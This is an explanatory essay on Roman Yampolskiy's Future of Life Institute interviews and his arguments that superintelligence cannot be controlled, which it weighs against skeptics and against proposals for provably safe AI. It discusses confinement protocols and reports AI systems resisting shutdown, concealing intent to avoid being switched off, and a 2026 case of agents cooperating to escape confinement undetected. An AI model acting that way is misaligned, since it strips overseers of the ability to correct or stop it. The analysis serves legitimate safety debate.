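# Roman Yampolskiy's Future of Life Institute Podcast interviews on uncontrollable AI (2023–2024)

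## Who is Roman Yampolskiy, and what did the two interviews cover?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people will never be able to control a machine far more intelligent than they are. He came to that view from computer security, and since about 2020 he has defended it in papers, a book and many podcasts. Gus Docker hosted two of the longer conversations on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. FLI published the first, *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023), on 26 May 2023, and the second, *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024), on 2 February 2024. Together they last a little over three hours.

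### The basic terms

Narrow AI handles one task or one field. A chess program is narrow even though it beats every human player, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do about all the intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Yampolskiy does not object to narrow AI. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example that a person can confirm a tic-tac-toe program is safe by checking its source code. He is pessimistic about the most advanced systems, above all a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

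Control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making the system's aims match what people want. People can have one without the other, as Yampolskiy shows with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Stop the car" on a highway at 65 miles an hour. If the car obeys literally, it brakes in the middle of traffic, and the passenger has control but gets something they did not want. If the car instead acts as what Yampolskiy calls an ideal advisor, a system that knows the passenger well and does what it judges best for them, it might drive on to the next exit. The passenger may be better off as a result, but the car has made the decision.

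He used the example in *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), an earlier FLI interview with Lucas Perry, who then hosted the podcast. Perry objected to how Yampolskiy ordered the terms. Yampolskiy treats alignment as one of several proposed ways to reach safety and control, along with hard-coded rules such as the three laws of robotics. Perry answered that "safe" already depends on what people value, so alignment can hardly be just one part of safety. Yampolskiy agreed about values and conceded that most AI safety researchers would find his ordering unintuitive. The disagreement matters because someone who would be content with a benevolent machine in charge can accept much of what Yampolskiy says about control and still feel hopeful, although Yampolskiy also doubts that alignment is achievable.

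### From poker bots to sealed boxes

Yampolskiy received his doctorate from the University at Buffalo in 2008 for work on behavioural biometrics, the practice of identifying people by how they act. In his dissertation, he applied the method to online poker bots, looking for ways to recognise them from their play and keep them out of the game. Poker rooms were full of bots at the time, and he ran a few himself, he told Perry in *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (2018), his first interview in FLI's AI Alignment Podcast series. This work led to the question of whether security could keep up as bots grew more capable.

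That background explains the standard he holds AI to. When thieves steal a credit card number, the bank issues a new card and everyone carries on. With superintelligence, he told Perry, the defender has an endless attack surface to guard and loses everything at the first failure. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) writes that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to bring that number to zero.

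Even so, his early proposals were constructive. In his 2011 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy rejected letting machines make ethical decisions and called instead for a new science of safety engineering. He challenged other researchers to develop systems that could prove their own safety even under recursive self-improvement, while rewriting themselves into more capable versions. Nate Hagens, who interviewed him on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, credited him with coining the term "AI safety" about fifteen years earlier, which fits the date of that paper. Hagens also introduced him as the originator of the field, which is too generous, since Yampolskiy told Perry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had started much of the work on possible kinds of minds that he draws on.

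Confinement, or "boxing", was the proposal that drew most on his training. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested keeping early AI systems inside a leakproof simulated world, and *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) set out a protocol for doing so. The protocol is modeled on the isolated machines that security researchers use to study computer viruses. The operators cut off the internet and decide what the system may read. They can limit its output to text, with no audio or video, or even to yes-or-no answers.

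Even then he said only that the protocol might delay the harm. Someone has to look at the output to learn anything from the experiment, and this lets information out of the box. A sufficiently clever system could use that channel to manipulate the observer, or could find a flaw in the hardware or software. By the 2018 interview he was calling confinement useful in the short term but hopeless in the long term. In 2026 he told Hagens that AI companies were doing basically what he and his colleagues had first suggested, and that it made systems "safer, not safe".

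In the Docker interviews, Yampolskiy continued two other habits from these years, collecting examples of AI failures and publicizing AI risk. By July 2018 he had a list of about 50 or 60 historical failures and was asking listeners to send more. He had been a fellow at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when its general policy was not to publish, but he told Perry he thought publishing was the better idea. Taxpayers fund his university, so he considers it his job to tell them about the risk. He said an FLI podcast was a poor place to do this because most of its listeners already agreed with him.

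### How he changed his mind

In July 2018 Perry asked Yampolskiy to summarize his approach to AI alignment and safety. Yampolskiy said it was a work in progress and that he was still trying to find out whether the problem had a solution. He later named this as his biggest open question. He had seen neither a proof nor a rigorous argument that people could control a superintelligence, and he thought researchers should settle that before spending more on solutions. Computer scientists routinely check whether a problem can be solved before trying to solve it. For example, lecturers don't ask students to solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish running), because Alan Turing proved that no general method exists.

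He was already skeptical then. When Perry asked how anyone could tell if the problem was solvable, Yampolskiy said that after millennia of law, religion and ethics, humanity was still failing to produce safe humans. That November, in the paper on AI failures, he called the zero-failure standard unachievable. *On Controllability of AI* concluded in 2020 that the control problem has no solution and that AI can at best be made safer, never completely safe.

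By the March 2021 interview, he was arguing that the problem was unsolvable, a question he had previously left open. He presented results on why people would be unable to predict, explain or understand a much smarter system. He concluded that if the problem is unsolvable, another billion dollars in research grants will not help, and people should act very differently. In 2018 he had been undecided because there was no proof either way, but now he asked his opponents for a proof and said there was nothing he would want more than for someone to prove him wrong. He told Hagens in 2026 that the change had taken him "almost a decade", which fits the dates if one counts from the 2011 papers.

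Yampolskiy's view of what to do about the problem has changed more than his view of the problem itself. In 2021 Perry doubted that rival states would ever agree to slow down, and Yampolskiy agreed, saying that stopping the research was another impossibility, short of suppressing civilisation altogether. In 2026 he told The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough, that the world needed a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and that "not doing things is very easy." He proposed that the United States and China press the leading companies so that all of them stop at once. Even so, the two positions are hard to reconcile, and the Docker interviews fall between them.

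### The host and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in 2014. Volunteers ran it at first, with co-founder Victoria Krakovna as coordinator, and according to *About us* it now has more than twenty full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. In *Our mission*, FLI says it aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks, and that companies are developing the most advanced AI unsafely. Gus Docker hosts and directs the podcast. According to his FLI profile, he studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and is active in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

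Yampolskiy and FLI knew each other well before these interviews. Yampolskiy (2016) had acknowledged Elon Musk and FLI as partial funders of his work, and Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, had asked him on FLI's behalf about its Beneficial AI conference, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles. These ties do not count against his arguments, but they mean that he was presenting them to an organisation that already shared his concern.

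The first Docker interview appeared nine weeks after FLI's best-known intervention, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. A week later Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May FLI's printable copy of the letter put the number at 27,565 and listed "Roman Yampolskiy, Professor" in its sample of the most prominent names.

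Yampolskiy could have written much of the letter. The signatories complained that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems, and these problems are close to his own research topics. But he has reason to doubt their remedy. They proposed that labs and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make advanced systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If his 2020 paper is right, no protocol could ever do that for a superintelligence, so a six-month pause could only delay the danger. FLI has since gone further, but not as far as Yampolskiy, who wants a permanent ban. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for a prohibition that could end once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

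### What the two episodes took up

FLI published full transcripts of both Perry interviews. For the Docker episodes, it published video and a list of timed chapters showing what the two men discussed and for how long.

The May 2023 episode lasts an hour and 42 minutes and has nine chapters. It opens with a quarter of an hour on objections to AI safety, then turns to whether robots will make people more aware of the risks. The next chapter is about whether early AI safety research, some of which Yampolskiy produced, was useful. Impossibility results, the centre of his own work, get only about ten minutes. Docker and Yampolskiy then spend nearly fourteen minutes on how much risk civilisation should accept, a topical question so soon after the letter. Most of the remaining time is spent on whether progress in AI will follow an exponential curve or an S-curve that levels off, whether accidents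 will increase, and whether anyone will ever know who was right. The last chapter is about the difference between an AI model and its output.

The February 2024 episode is slightly shorter, at an hour and 31 minutes, but has thirteen chapters and covers more technical subjects. It begins with the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. AI researchers had half-jokingly adopted it to depict a language model as an alien mass behind a friendly mask. The conversation then turns to scaling laws and whether they will hold for AI that acts more like an agent. These laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The next chapter is about whether humans are more general than AIs.

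The core of the episode is a 24-minute discussion of whether AI models are explainable, whether one AI could explain another, what evidence there is that AI is uncontrollable, and how far anyone can verify it. The two then ask whether AI will be aligned by default and whether a human-like design would be safer than the current path. The last half hour covers robotics, obstacles to AI in the economy, innovation with existing models, and accidents again.

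The timing explains much of that list. CRC Press released his book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), three weeks later, on 23 February. A library's chapter list for the book includes unexplainability, unverifiability, uncontrollability, accidents and "Humans are Not AGI". Each of these has a close counterpart in the second interview. The final chapter, "Skepticism", has its counterpart in the first interview, which Docker began with the reasons people give for not worrying about AI at all.

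## How does he answer the objections to worrying about AI?

Before the May 2023 episode, Yampolskiy had published two catalogues of objections to worrying about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 objections in six classes. Some skeptics put other problems first, and some have technical doubts, such as whether superintelligence is possible. Others object to safety research itself, or argue on ethical grounds that smarter beings deserve to replace us. The fifth class, which he labels "biased", includes the complaint that many safety researchers do not write code, and the sixth is miscellaneous.

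Two months before the interview, in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted a larger collection of objections into ten classes, this time mostly by the mistake they think the skeptic is making.

| Class | Typical objection |
|---|---|
| Illusions about time | AGI is centuries away |
| Unsure, so don't worry | We do not understand consciousness, so we cannot predict AI |
| Something else takes priority | Climate change is more urgent |
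| Something is impossible | Nobody can build superintelligence |
| We will be in control | AI is only a tool, and people are the danger |
| Giving up, or trusting to faith | A superintelligence will be kind |
| Negative anthropocentrism | Machines lack emotions, so they cannot be aggressive |
| Gatekeeping | Only people who build AI can judge it |
| Predicting from history | Regulation tamed earlier technologies |
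| Miscellaneous | Talk of danger will scare off funding |

A reader of this scheme learns that an objection is wrong before reading it, so each reply needs checking on its own.

Most of Yampolskiy's replies rest on placing the burden of proof on developers. He wants them to show that their systems are safe, whatever the systems learn and whoever uses them, and he compares this to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone. Under this standard, he only has to show that the danger is real, while a skeptic has to show that it is negligible. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it does not support his near certainty of disaster.

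Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue of objections also includes his own position. He coins the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that safe AI is possible. The term describes him well, since he had told Perry two months earlier that the control problem was unsolvable. Yet he lists "AI Can't be Safe" as an objection and answers that not trying is the first step towards failure.

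### Is it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that the future is too uncertain for anyone to plan usefully for advanced AI. The computer scientist Michael Littman made a similar argument in 2015, saying that designing safety mechanisms for AGI before anyone understands AGI is a bit like engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than AGI, so researchers should use whatever time they have. This is a good answer to Ng because it holds however far away AGI is. Forecasts that AGI is centuries away also look worse now than when they were made. In September 2026, Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that the leading labs had more or less created a junior machine learning researcher, able to write code and run experiments. He thought recursive self-improvement could start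 around 2027.

Littman's objection is harder to answer, because he doubts that early work does any good. Yampolskiy points to the number of safety papers, many of them his own, but that doesn't show that the work is useful. His work on confinement is better evidence, since he did it before there were AI systems to confine, and AI companies now use similar measures.

He also has a weaker argument for people who give superintelligence almost no chance of existing. He writes that even the tiniest probability outweighs their skepticism once it is multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. The same calculation would justify unlimited spending to prevent any imaginable disaster. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the wager in their footnotes and concede that it is not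 strong enough to convince.

### Do present harms matter more?

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the misuse of algorithms, points out that algorithms already make insurance more expensive for people with low credit scores and send more police to over-policed neighbourhoods. She writes that this looks like old-fashioned power to the people being judged. Other skeptics would put climate change, pandemics or war ahead of AI.

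Yampolskiy answers that nobody has to choose. Researchers can work on both, but money and public attention are limited, and in practice he does choose. He said on The Great Simplification that when he spoke at a climate change conference, his advice was to "just prioritize risks". He argued that the planet might take a hundred years to boil people alive, while superintelligence would arrive in two or three years and either solve the climate problem or kill everyone.

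In both papers he adds that a safe superintelligence could solve the other problems too, so anyone who funds AI safety is indirectly helping with climate change and pandemics. This conflicts with his own conclusions, because people cannot count on a superintelligence to fix the climate if they cannot control it. His remaining argument, about timing, depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. It also does not address the part of O'Neil's complaint that is about who holds power now.

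### Would a machine have any drive to harm us?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known version of this objection. He argued that people want resources and influence because evolution gave them those drives, which nobody has a reason to build into machines. Some had suggested that a robot told to fetch coffee might destroy everything in its path and stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that its makers would have to be both "extremely talented engineers" and "extremely stupid and careless".

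Yampolskiy answers in a single sentence, citing a 2008 paper on basic AI drives by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argues that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist people. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Extra money, computing power and skill would also help it with almost any goal, so these drives can appear without anyone programming them. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the related point that a heat-seeking missile steers towards its target without feeling aggression.

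Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also report the objections that Omohundro does not explain how the drives would arise, and that a system might settle for a good enough result or reach its goal without gathering more resources. They dismiss these as "simply alternative methods for machines to dominate", but a machine that settles for a good enough result need not dominate anyone. Omohundro's argument shows that nobody has to program the drives in, but not that every capable system will have them or how strong they will be.

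There is now some evidence from real systems. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification about a recent case in which thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints and break out of confinement. That is far short of a takeover, but it fits Omohundro's reasoning that a system has a reason to get past a restriction that blocks its task. It also counts against LeCun's faith in obvious safeguards.

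### Could we switch it off?

The computer designer Jeff Hawkins accepted that a machine copying itself across a network could do great harm, but argued that it could not kill everyone because people can always turn off a computer network, "even if painful".

When people suggest unplugging an advanced AI, Yampolskiy usually replies that computer viruses are already a crude kind of malevolent AI, and nobody can simply turn those off. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he told the host, Geoff Nielson, that viewers suggest this under every interview he gives, but that an advanced system would be distributed, have backups and be smarter than the people trying to unplug it.

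The comparison with viruses works for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. It is less convincing for the largest systems, which need data centres that their owners can shut down, though the owners would have to know when to do so. A system that predicts it will be shut down if it alarms people has an incentive to avoid alarming them. Yampolskiy told Hagens that nobody detected the escaped agents for months, and he wondered what else people had missed.

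Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, found it hard to see why anyone would install AI on a large scale without a lot of testing. Yampolskiy answers that testing itself may be dangerous, because a capable system could escape before anyone decides whether to release it. He therefore has a good answer to Hawkins's "always", but he needs his general case against control to show that every off switch must fail.

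### Will greater intelligence bring better morals?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has documented a long decline in human violence. Some writers extend this trend to machines, including Mark Waser, who wrote the 2011 paper *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*. They argue that if people became kinder as their societies grew more sophisticated, a superintelligence might be kinder still.

Yampolskiy replies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He writes that the thesis "directly" demonstrates his point, but the thesis itself needs support. Oddly, one of the two works he cites for it is a paper he co-wrote about an AGI changing its goals "in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis".

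The 2023 survey has a better argument. Intelligence would make a machine moral only if objective moral truths existed, the machine could discover them, and knowing them moved it to act on them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that a system could understand human wellbeing very well and still deceive people.

The human trend may also have a different cause. Yampolskiy told Hagens that people have roughly equal power, so a group can control any one of them. If that is what restrains people, greater intelligence alone would not restrain a machine far more capable than everyone else. This is his most successful reply, although it shows only that kindness is not guaranteed, not that a superintelligence would probably be cruel or indifferent.

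### Will progress level off?

The Future of Life Institute titles an eleven-minute section of the first Docker interview "Exponential or S-curve?" The two curves look alike until the S-curve starts to flatten. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued in 2018 that AI was heading for the flat part. He wrote that gains in computing power had already slowed and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have to end within about a decade. In 2026, Hagens raised a physical version of the objection with Yampolskiy, that AI needs ever more energy, metals and water.

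Yampolskiy accepts that there are limits but replies that they only help if they lie below human ability, since a machine can be dangerous without being infinitely intelligent. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish where the limits are. He told Hagens that AI was already so close to human level that it would "definitely" not run out of resources before reaching it, and that the cost of using AI was collapsing.

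In 2021 he had also cited scaling laws as evidence that AI was not hitting limits. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. The error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computing and α is a small positive number. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent.

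Both sides can therefore use these laws. Error keeps falling as models grow, but each step costs far more than the one before, so steady progress requires either exponential spending or better methods. The laws also describe error in predicting text and do not predict which abilities a model will gain.

Yampolskiy described to Hagens an AI system that could do the work of a junior machine learning researcher. Such a system is a more direct test of the prediction that AI would stall in the early 2020s. If the labs have one that can write code and run experiments, the prediction was wrong.

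That still does not show which curve AI is on, because it could be on the steep part of either. Programmers can also check code by running it, and progress may be slower in work that is harder to check. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy overstated their case when they called the S-curve claim "readily disproven", but Yampolskiy was right that AI was not close to a ceiling.

### Will accidents increase, and will they change minds?

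Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in 2019 that he expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and expected people to learn from those failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for such warnings to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. They also predict that more capable technologies will probably bring bigger problems.

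The kind of incident is a better test of that prediction than the number of incidents, because many more people use AI now than in 2023. In 2023, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions, and it typically failed by giving a bad answer. In the 2026 case that Yampolskiy described, thousands of agents escaped confinement. That is a bigger problem, as the survey predicted, but one case cannot show whether accidents are becoming more common.

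Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he would have expected the agents' escape to scare people out of building anything more capable, and that it was "a bit annoying" to see them carry on. But he saw some good signs. The US government had banned a few models, and leaders of top labs had suggested they might be open to pausing. At least two labs had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. About 1,200 lab employees had asked the government to make it possible for them to slow down.

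Pauses like these could give the labs time for the kind of correction Shah had in mind. But they were short, and no leading lab has given up on building more capable systems. Shah's hope also depends on people noticing the small failures, and it took them months to notice the escaped agents.

### Are the skeptics biased?

Yampolskiy suggests that many AI researchers and executives cannot judge the danger fairly because their careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI. He compares them to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe, and says any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest. This conflict is a good reason not to take a company's word for the safety of its own product, but it doesn't refute anyone's argument. What Facebook paid LeCun has no bearing on whether his claim about drives is true, though Omohundro's reasoning does count against it.

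Yampolskiy admits that the same suspicion would apply to him. At the end of the 2021 paper, he declares that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field, and that as a human being he also has an interest in not being exterminated. He was less even-handed on Digital Disruption, where he said that people who call themselves optimists are confessing to a strong bias. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are more careful, writing that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda and suggesting that readers consider the possibility on both sides.

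He also considers very few people qualified to judge the risk. He discounts psychologists and web developers because they have no training in the subject, and most AI researchers because building AI is a different skill from making it safe. He says an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. That leaves mainly AI safety researchers, who are most likely to agree with him. Yet he objects when skeptics dismiss safety researchers for not writing code. He also ends the paper by proposing that impartial juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence, which is a better idea than excluding so many people.

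Agreement among safety researchers may also be weaker evidence of AI risk than it seems. In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that only people who find the first arguments for AI risk persuasive go on to hear the deeper ones, and they use this to explain why weak objections survive in public. But the same selection would fill the field with believers even if the arguments were poor.

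Ben Garfinkel is a useful test of the charge because his career gives him no obvious reason to play down the danger. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he was a research fellow at the Oxford institute, wanted AI safety to keep growing and considered work on AI one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. But he thought the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had inspired.

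## Why does he say superintelligence cannot be controlled, and does the argument hold?

Yampolskiy bases his case against control on impossibility results, which are proofs or arguments that no method can achieve a stated goal, rather than on guesses about what a superintelligence would want. In his 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI*, he asks how people could benefit from a superior intelligence while remaining "safely in control". He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and requires control and safety with 100 per cent certainty.

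He argues that no kind of control keeps people both safe and in charge. He also argues that controlling a system requires people to predict, explain and verify what it does, and that each of these has a proven limit. If solving one problem requires solving an unsolvable one, the first is unsolvable too. That reasoning is valid, but it rules out control only if control requires doing what those limits make impossible.

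Yampolskiy's own survey with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb is a good check on the paper. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) grades how well dozens of impossibility results had been proved, and it makes noticeably more modest claims about several of them than the paper does.

### Four kinds of control

The 2020 paper has a fuller version of the self-driving car example. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would do them good.

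Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He modelled the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given system.

The paradox shows that no machine can follow every possible order, because some orders contradict themselves. But a passenger whose car obeyed all the others would still have as much control as anyone could want. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof holds only "under degenerate conditions", and that it applies equally to controlling a person, or even oneself. It therefore cannot explain why a superintelligence would be harder to control than anything else.

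Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that those wiser people would not be us. They might come to believe that having children is wrong, and let humanity die out. He adds that an ideal advisor must have different values from ours, because otherwise it would be of little use. This last step fails, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to live and still be useful by knowing more about medicine.

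He is right, though, that someone whose advisor makes every decision is not in control. He compares such people to babies, who benefit from the care of much more intelligent parents but do not make the decisions.

Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between explicit and delegated control, and offers no separate proof against either. Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research on implicit, aligned and delegated control. The formal proof therefore covers only explicit control, which Yampolskiy considers undesirable because literal obedience is dangerous.

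### What people cannot know about a smarter system

In his proof of unpredictability, Yampolskiy argues that no person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof is about predicting every specific action, which is more than safety requires. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, but can predict that it will win and that it will never move a bishop like a knight. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that imperfect predictions can still be precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

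He made the point better on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), where he said that squirrels planning to kill humans would never consider the methods humans could come up with. People who try to list everything a superintelligence must not do may have the same trouble. He told Fridman that defenders could keep up for a while, but not indefinitely.

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough for people to understand. A neural network's answer may depend on billions of numbers. A complete list of them would be too long to understand, and any shorter summary would leave something out. But people often need much less than a full explanation. For example, a regulator can find out whether a lending program used an applicant's race without understanding the whole program.

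Unverifiability means nobody can be completely certain that a proof or a program contains no mistakes. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

Yampolskiy also borrows from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 that the simplest perfectly successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People cannot model a superintelligence, he reasons, so they cannot control one. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem is about the best possible regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being the best. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather, though it never holds the temperature perfectly steady.

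### What Rice's theorem proves

The mathematician Henry Rice published the most precise of these results in 1953. His theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has such a property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "fire". For any program P, they could write another program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction with harm to humans in place of printing, and concluded that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will hurt people.

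However, the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a heating controller might read a requested temperature x and set the heating to min(x, 25), the smaller of x and 25 degrees. Since min(x, 25) ≤ 25 for every x, the controller can never set the heating above 25 degrees, whichever of the infinitely many possible temperatures is requested.

This also weakens another of Yampolskiy's arguments. He writes that a general AI faces infinitely many situations, so infinitely many problems will remain no matter how many its developers fix. Developers cannot test infinitely many cases, but they can sometimes prove something about all of them. Nobody has such a proof for an advanced AI, but the infinite number of situations does not by itself rule one out.

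Rice's theorem also allows for a cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others. It will reject some harmless programs, but it will never approve a dangerous one.

Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could in theory design a particular AI to be safe, but he doubts that the first AGI will be one of those. He estimates the odds from conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference draws about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop draws up to 100, or 1 per cent. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, those 100 count as 1,000, and their share rises to about 9 per cent. He concludes that there is about a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

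Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, since a few large companies lead the field and employ their own safety researchers. A better reason to share his worry is that developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, so even a careful team has to investigate the program afterwards.

### "No guarantee" does not mean "will fail"

All these results limit certainty, but none of them gives a probability that control will fail. A failure that nobody can rule out may still be extremely unlikely. For example, nobody can guarantee that a random 128-bit encryption key will protect a file, because an attacker might guess it on the first attempt. But the chance of that is 1 in 2^128, or about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion, so people reasonably call the file secure.

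Brcic and Yampolskiy draw this distinction. They conclude that nobody can ever obtain a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, but write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy goes much further and writes that a safe design for superintelligence does not exist, which none of his theorems shows. He even quotes Yudkowsky's warning against this kind of claim. Calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it.

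Yampolskiy replies that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when all of humanity is at stake. He made a similar point on The Great Simplification in 2026, describing control as a perpetual safety machine that could never fail, even if hacked. This is a serious argument about how much risk people should accept and for how long, but it needs an estimate of the risk, which impossibility results do not provide. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how strong a probabilistic guarantee would be enough, and compare the question to Pascal's wager.

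Yampolskiy ends the 2020 paper less bleakly than its main claim would suggest, writing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He suggests relying on collections of narrow AIs, which are individually easier to control, and keeping some way to undo a decision to put AI in charge.

### Could an AI prove that it is safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, offer the most direct reply. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of FLI, and Steve Omohundro wrote the paper on AI drives that Yampolskiy uses against LeCun. They agree with Yampolskiy that a powerful, hostile AI will probably find any flaw, but they conclude the opposite, that people should build systems that come with proofs of safety. Their reason is that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

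Their main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. The computer checks the proof first and runs the program only if the proof is valid. People write the specification, with AI helping them to leave nothing out. AI does most of the rest, discovering the method, writing the code and finding the proof.

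Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Splitting a proof into shorter ones makes the search much smaller. In the simplest case, a search for one proof of length 2n considers 2^(2n) candidates, while searches for two proofs of length n consider 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, splitting reduces the number of candidates from about 1.1 trillion to about 2 million.

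Checking a finished proof is easy by comparison. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for a proof language called Metamath that is only 300 lines long. A short, simple program like this can reject a false proof however clever its author is, which undermines one of Yampolskiy's central claims, that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. He thinks this requirement leads to an infinite regress, in which people need one controlled superintelligence before they can control another.

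The method already works on a small scale. With great effort, people have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will make such proofs routine, and AI has become much better at mathematics since they wrote. They also want chips that will not run unproven code. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then the processors that run AI.

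David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their designs combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that can show that the probability of harm stays below a chosen limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider this kind of probabilistic guarantee attainable.

Yampolskiy had already answered the general idea in 2020. One of his objections is that nobody knows how to write the specification. A rule that no one may enter a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to state formally, but nobody has formally stated "do not harm humanity". A proof covers only what is in the specification. The heating controller above would meet its specification even if the people in the house froze.

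Another objection is that a proof about a real machine depends on a model of the physical world, which may be wrong. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that physicists keep revising their laws. He also doubts the verifier, because its designers could have made a mistake, and he adds that every new version of the AI would need a new proof.

The doubt about the verifier is the weakest of these objections. Many people can examine 300 lines of code, and independent checkers can test the same proof. The other two are much stronger, because an AI that acts in the world can do harm in ways its designers failed to describe.

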